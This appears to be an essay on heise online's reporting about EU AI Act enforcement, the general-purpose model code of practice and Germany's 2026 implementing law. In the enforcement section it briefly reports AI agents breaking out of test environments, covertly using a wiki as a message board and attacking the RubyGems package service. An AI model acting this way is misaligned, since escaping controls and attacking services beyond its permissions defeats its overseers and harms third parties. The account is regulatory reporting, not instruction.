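heise online reported on that last step and gave general-purpose AI a passage of its own. It said the category "also includes AI chatbots", which blurs the difference between model and system, and that their inclusion was not in the interests of companies such as Google or Microsoft. That is fair as far as it goes, though three governments had put up the most visible resistance, with European companies in mind. At least in the English version, the article also presents social scoring and manipulation as examples of high-risk systems, although the Act bans them. heise had made the same mistake about social scoring in December 2022.

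News coverage of Germany's decision included little about dangers from the most advanced models. The quotations from Wissing are about competitiveness, and Bloomberg (2024) mentioned "systemic risk" only in a background paragraph near the end. This reflects the politics at the time, since Wissing was arguing about the burden on business.

### The code of practice

The Act left the details of the model duties to a code of practice, so the three governments got part of the approach they wanted, but the duties themselves are binding. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it with more than 1,400 participants, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models. Signing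 is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, while Meta refused.

heise online covered the code in an article with the initials "(nie)" and no byline, so nothing connects it with Krempl. It explains well that the code binds nobody and does not protect a signatory whose measures turn out to be inadequate. It is less reliable on details. The duties began on 2 August 2025, not in the "second half of August", and the rules on reserving copyright are in the EU's copyright directive, not in a "DSA Directive".

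A paragraph in the middle of the article covers safety risks, starting with fake nude images and going on to national security, discrimination, bad health advice and radicalising chatbots. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and tools for digital attacks come last, as "one of the possibilities to be examined". The code itself has different priorities. It requires every signatory of the safety chapter to examine four risks: such weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The article does not mention loss of control. The only critic of the safety chapter it quotes is Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom, who objected that providers would always have to look out for new risks and would face legal uncertainty. It does not quote a safety researcher in response.

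### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. Two days earlier, Bergt (2026) had previewed the changes for taz in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*. The headline was about watermarks for AI images, which more of the paper's readers were likely to notice than the Commission's new power.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or have others test it. It can also order a developer to reduce risks, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Before such an order, it will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined just for giving a misleading answer to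 a request for information.

The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers at the end of August. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board, and the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report. On 11 September researchers published an account of an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That day Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort.

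n-tv's *EU-Kommission* (2026) stressed the threat of fines. heise online (2026) announced its article on social media with the headline "Bringt euren Laden in Ordnung" ("Get your house in order"), which turns Regnier's remark about the providers into a command addressed to them. The teaser put models that had broken out of test environments first. Loss of control, which heise's article of July 2025 had left out, was now the reason for the story.

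Regnier also said that the AI Act was "fully enforced", and Cornelißen repeated this in the introduction. This is true of the Commission's new powers but not of the whole Act, because the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties. Enforcement is incomplete even for models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that the rules become enforceable only in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

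The incidents bear directly on the 2023 argument. If a model breaks out of its developer's own test environment, no customer has applied it to anything, so rules for applications come too late. A defender of the joint paper could reply that an agent is a system and that the developer was using it. The Act's definition is also a problem because it excludes models in development before release, and a provider could try to rely on that exclusion. It therefore matters which versions were on the European market. According to Cornelißen, heise reported that the Commission would not comment on this.

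In October the Commission demanded answers about AI risks from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an agency report in Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). On 5 December, Seyfferth's *Laut Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the EU was preparing proceedings against both companies.

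## Supervision: who enforces the rules in Germany and Europe, and from when

The Commission's powers over OpenAI and Anthropic come from the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI, so if a program for ranking job applicants breaks the AI Act, a German applicant has to complain to a German office. Germany didn't settle which office until July 2026. heise online covered the dispute for two years, but its reports have initials instead of a byline, so nothing connects them with Krempl.

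### What a supervisor does

The AI Act uses the supervision model of product safety law. Anyone can sell a toaster without official permission, but a market surveillance authority can test toasters already in the shops and have dangerous ones removed. Under the AI Act, such an authority receives complaints, demands documents from providers and tests systems. It can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market, and can impose fines.

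A notifying authority has the narrower job of deciding which outside testing bodies are competent to inspect high-risk systems, and then supervising those bodies. Only some high-risk systems need such an inspection.

Data protection authorities enforce a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data whether or not AI is involved. The federal data protection commissioner's office, BfDI (2026), told the Bundestag that the AI Act sets product safety requirements, while the GDPR determines whether and how far an organisation may process personal data. It added that the AI Act would work only if the authorities enforcing the two laws cooperated.

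For the ranking program, the market surveillance authority would examine the product, including whether the provider had checked the training data for bias and whether a recruiter could overrule the result. The data protection authority would ask the employer what legal basis it had for feeding in people's CVs and whether it had told them. Even a well-built program can fail this second check. Software that controls the pumps in a waterworks may involve no personal data at all, in which case the data protection authority would have nothing to examine.

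### Earlier debates in Berlin

German politicians had debated AI policy for years before they had to choose a supervisor. In 2018 the Bundestag set up a study commission on AI, which delivered its final report on 28 October 2020. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (Röspel, 2020), 38 members of parliament and outside experts worked on the report for two years and produced about 800 pages.

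Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft* (2019) summarised the discussions of the commission's working group on the economy, which covered support for start-ups, shared data and "sandboxes" for trying out ideas quickly. A minority objected that public money should go only to AI that serves the common good. The group on work, education and research concluded that AI was changing too fast, and its uses were too varied, for detailed rules. Its summary, Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung* (2020), recommended concentrating on the general framework and reported that only 6% of German companies were using AI in 2020.

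Achim Berg, president of the industry association Bitkom, praised the final report as a "mammoth work" and a lasting work of reference (Bitkom, 2020). It was easy for him to praise the report because a study commission only makes recommendations.

The federal government adopted its national AI strategy in November 2018, when the commission had barely started, and promised three billion euros by 2025. It raised the sum to five billion in December 2020. The strategy was mainly a programme for research and industry.

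By the time the Bundestag held a hearing on generative AI in May 2023, the debate had moved on to how the EU's draft law should treat general-purpose AI. A hearing collects opinions but does not make findings. The documents from these years come from participants and lobbyists, and do not show what Krempl thought of the debates.

### The agency or the data protection authorities

In May 2024 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the federal and state data protection authorities, asked for its members to enforce the AI Act. According to heise online's *Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act*, the conference argued that the Act already provided for these authorities to have this role in sensitive fields such as law enforcement, border control, elections and the courts. It also said that they had experience with complaints and European cooperation, and that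 they would be responsible under the GDPR anyway whenever an AI system processed personal data. Companies would get "advice and supervision from a single source". The conference's bid excluded cars, finance and critical infrastructure.

The article does not include an opposing view. The English version also says that the federal commissioner "will speak on behalf of Germany" on a new European AI board, which would have been true only if the conference had won. The German original may be correct, because German marks reported speech with a special verb form that is easily lost in translation.

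heise online also reported opposing views from a hearing in the Bundestag's digital committee. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association argued for the Bundesnetzagentur, saying that only a central authority would supervise companies equally strictly everywhere. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI, did not want to leave supervision to data and consumer protection advocates, and stressed cost and competitiveness. The regulation expert Lajla Fetic considered both the Bundesnetzagentur and the data protection authorities generally suitable, but had doubts about the latter because the AI Act is mainly a product safety law.

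heise also cited a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation in favour of the agency. In it, Martini and Botta (2024) had compared four existing authorities: the cartel office, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the federal data protection commissioner and the Bundesnetzagentur. They preferred the last partly because it already enforced the EU's Digital Services Act against online platforms.

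This account is fuller than the first, but the English version mistranslates the name of Sprind, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation (*Sprunginnovationen*, literally "leap innovations"), as "Federal Agency for Skydiving Innovations".

Both sides claimed that their plan would avoid duplication, and each was right about part of the market. The data protection authorities stay involved with a program that ranks applicants under either plan, so adding the Bundesnetzagentur means two supervisors, but the agency is the obvious choice for a machine that sorts screws. Uniformity is a clearer argument for the agency, because the states' data protection authorities are independent of each other and can disagree about the same product.

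Deciding who should supervise the police was harder. In September 2025, a draft from the digital ministry proposed an "independent chamber" within the Bundesnetzagentur. The states' data protection authorities protested, and Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". Kamp argued that EU law had already given the job to data protection authorities, and that the wording the ministry relied on was meant only for other countries.

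heise online was less neutral this time. After quoting Kamp, the article calls it "obvious" that the EU had not intended new bodies, and says it is unclear why the government was taking a special path. At least in English, the reporter seems to adopt one party's reading of a disputed provision. The article does quote the start-up association's chairwoman, Verena Pausder, who called the authorities' position "small-minded". It also describes the chamber as responsible for high-risk systems in general. According to an expert at a press briefing, Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the dispute concerned biometrics, law enforcement, justice, elections and democracy.

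Article 74(8) of the AI Act gives member states more choice than Kamp suggested. They can name either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, and the article does not restrict the second option to particular countries. A month later the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) itself called the assignment to data protection authorities a "possibility" that the draft had wrongly left out. It gave more weight to the practical objection that two authorities would check the same police systems. The chamber could still be unlawful if it was not independent enough, and the expert at the briefing thought it might breach EU law.

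The ministry's defence was not strong either. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute on the digital society, the draft rejected the federal data protection commissioner partly to avoid splitting responsibilities between authorities. The law that followed nevertheless splits them among many authorities.

### The implementing law

The AI Act's duties apply without a German law, but national authorities have to enforce them. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, as the government's bill in the Bundestag acknowledges. Germany missed that date by almost a year. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025, so for about a year and a half, people in Germany who suspected that an AI system was banned had no national AI supervisor to turn to.

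The cabinet approved the bill, known as the KI-MIG, in February 2026. heise online attributed the delay to the collapse of the previous coalition and the election that followed. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised "lean AI supervision" without "an additional bloated authority". heise commented that the Bundesnetzagentur was slowly becoming a "super-authority", which is a fair description because it also regulates energy, railways, post and telecommunications.

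Two details in that article need correcting. It says that the data protection authorities had claimed "the sole AI supervision", but even their 2024 proposal included exceptions. By September 2025 the states' authorities had said that neither side needed all the powers, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025). The article also quotes a description of the Bundesnetzagentur as the notifying authority, but for high-risk systems that role belongs to the BSI, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

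The only critic quoted by name is Sarah Bäumchen of ZVEI, the electrical and digital industry association, who wanted changes to the AI Act itself. Bäumchen complained that the rules for machinery and medical devices already cover the safety of AI, so manufacturers face two sets of rules.

In the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur and repeated the 2024 argument about uniform supervision. But the bill left the states in charge of supervising AI in their own public bodies, and KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) warned that a company selling a high-risk system to schools might have to deal with 16 supervisors. States can avoid this by delegating the task to the Bundesnetzagentur.

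A similar problem arose with banks. The draft made the financial supervisor BaFin responsible only for AI "directly" connected with a regulated financial activity. BaFin would presumably supervise a bank's credit-scoring program, while the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise its program for ranking job applicants. In a paper published by the Bundestag, the Bundesrat asked to delete "directly" because it saw no reason for the extra condition.

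On 10 June, the Bundestag's digital committee completed its recommendation on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Bundestag passed the amended bill the next evening with the votes of CDU/CSU and SPD. AfD, Greens and the Left voted against.

heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* is the most balanced of its reports on the subject. It gives the data protection authorities' demand accurately, as a claim to particularly sensitive high-risk systems. AlgorithmWatch complains in it that there is still no compulsory register of AI used by public authorities, and Bitkom warns that different states might judge identical systems differently. On the same day, Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) had called the law good news for companies, so the warning was a reservation and not a rejection. heise also reports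 the government's answer that responsibilities can be clearly separated, but not the Bundesrat's doubts about BaFin.

According to the article, the system would cost the federal government 15.9 million euros a year and the states 33.1 million. Although a federal agency is at the centre of the system, the states would bear about two thirds of the cost, which suggests how much of the work remains with them. The article ends with fines of up to 50,000 euros for failing to cooperate or provide information. The AI Act itself allows much higher fines for banned practices, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

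The Bundesrat approved the law in July after an attempt to call the mediation committee failed (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The text published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), is dated 22 July, and the law took effect a week later.

Since then the Bundesnetzagentur has taken complaints about AI and passed them on when another authority is responsible. It supervises certain systems in education, critical infrastructure and worker management, and checks compliance with the bans in its own areas. BaFin and the states' media authorities remain responsible for the sectors they know. The Bundesnetzagentur is also setting up a sandbox in which small companies can develop and test systems under supervision, an idea the study commission discussed in 2019.

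The data protection authorities lost the contest for the main supervisory role but remain important. MLex's *Germany’s latest AI enforcement plan answers data watchdogs' wish for bigger role* had predicted that a revised plan would give the state authorities substantially more influence. According to the consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, they matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur for most companies that use AI. That is plausible, because the GDPR applies to an ordinary office chatbot as soon as somebody types in a customer's name, while the AI Act imposes few requirements on such a system.

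### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Bundesnetzagentur started work four days before most high-risk duties were due to apply, but the EU had already postponed those duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had proposed the omnibus in *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025).

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans already in the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
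| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The argument for delay is that technical standards are missing. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a provider needs a standard to know how to measure this and what result is good enough. At the 2024 hearing, Kilian urged the standards committees to finish by the following summer, but they did not. Without the standards, a careful company might spend a lot of money on tests that turn out to be the wrong ones. But the duties protect people such as job applicants and pupils, who did not cause the delay and now have to wait another 16 months for that protection.

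heise online's *Omnibus AI Act*, about the Council's negotiating position, explains the missing standards and gives both new dates correctly. Its subheading, however, says that high-risk systems "will be banned later". They will remain legal, with duties attached, as the article itself makes clear further down. heise had previously described banned social scoring as merely high-risk, so this is the same confusion in the other direction. The English text also attributes the position to the "European Council", the body of heads of state and government, when it means the Council of ministers.

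The Omnibus made one part of the law stricter by banning the use of AI to produce sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. heise traces the demand for the ban to the many such images people had made with Grok, the image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI. It also notes that groups such as HateAid had long wanted a ban on apps that put someone's face into pornography. This background is useful because the new dates alone would make the whole package look like deregulation.

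heise's article does not mention the objection that the delay could exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. Under the original timetable, high-risk systems on offer or in use before 2 August 2026 had to comply only after a significant change to their design, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. If that cut-off moves with the duties, a provider could sell a program for ranking applicants in November 2027, leave its design alone, and never have to meet the requirements. An employer might use it for ten years.

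This has limits. Providers update most software often, and the updates eventually add up to a significant change, though the Act leaves room for argument about when. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, and the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws apply throughout. The objection is therefore strongest for private companies that buy a system once and rarely change it. On 31 July Bergt told taz readers that the EU had postponed important rules, and gave the reasons.

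### Liability and the Council of Europe

A person harmed by an AI system can also go to court, but may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the system. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make such claims easier. When heise online ran the English headline *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive* in February 2025, the Commission had only announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Some lawmakers and member states tried to save it. The Commission formally withdrew it that summer, according to Kroet (2025) in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*.

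The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, negotiated its own convention on AI, which the EU signed in September 2024. heise online's *EU signs AI convention* devotes considerable space to critics. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch objected that states could choose between soft measures and binding laws, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had warned of a "missed opportunity". The article also mentions the exceptions for national security and research, and quotes the Commission's explanation that signing expresses an intention to join. The criticism matters less inside the EU, where the AI Act is already binding, than in signatory countries without such a law.
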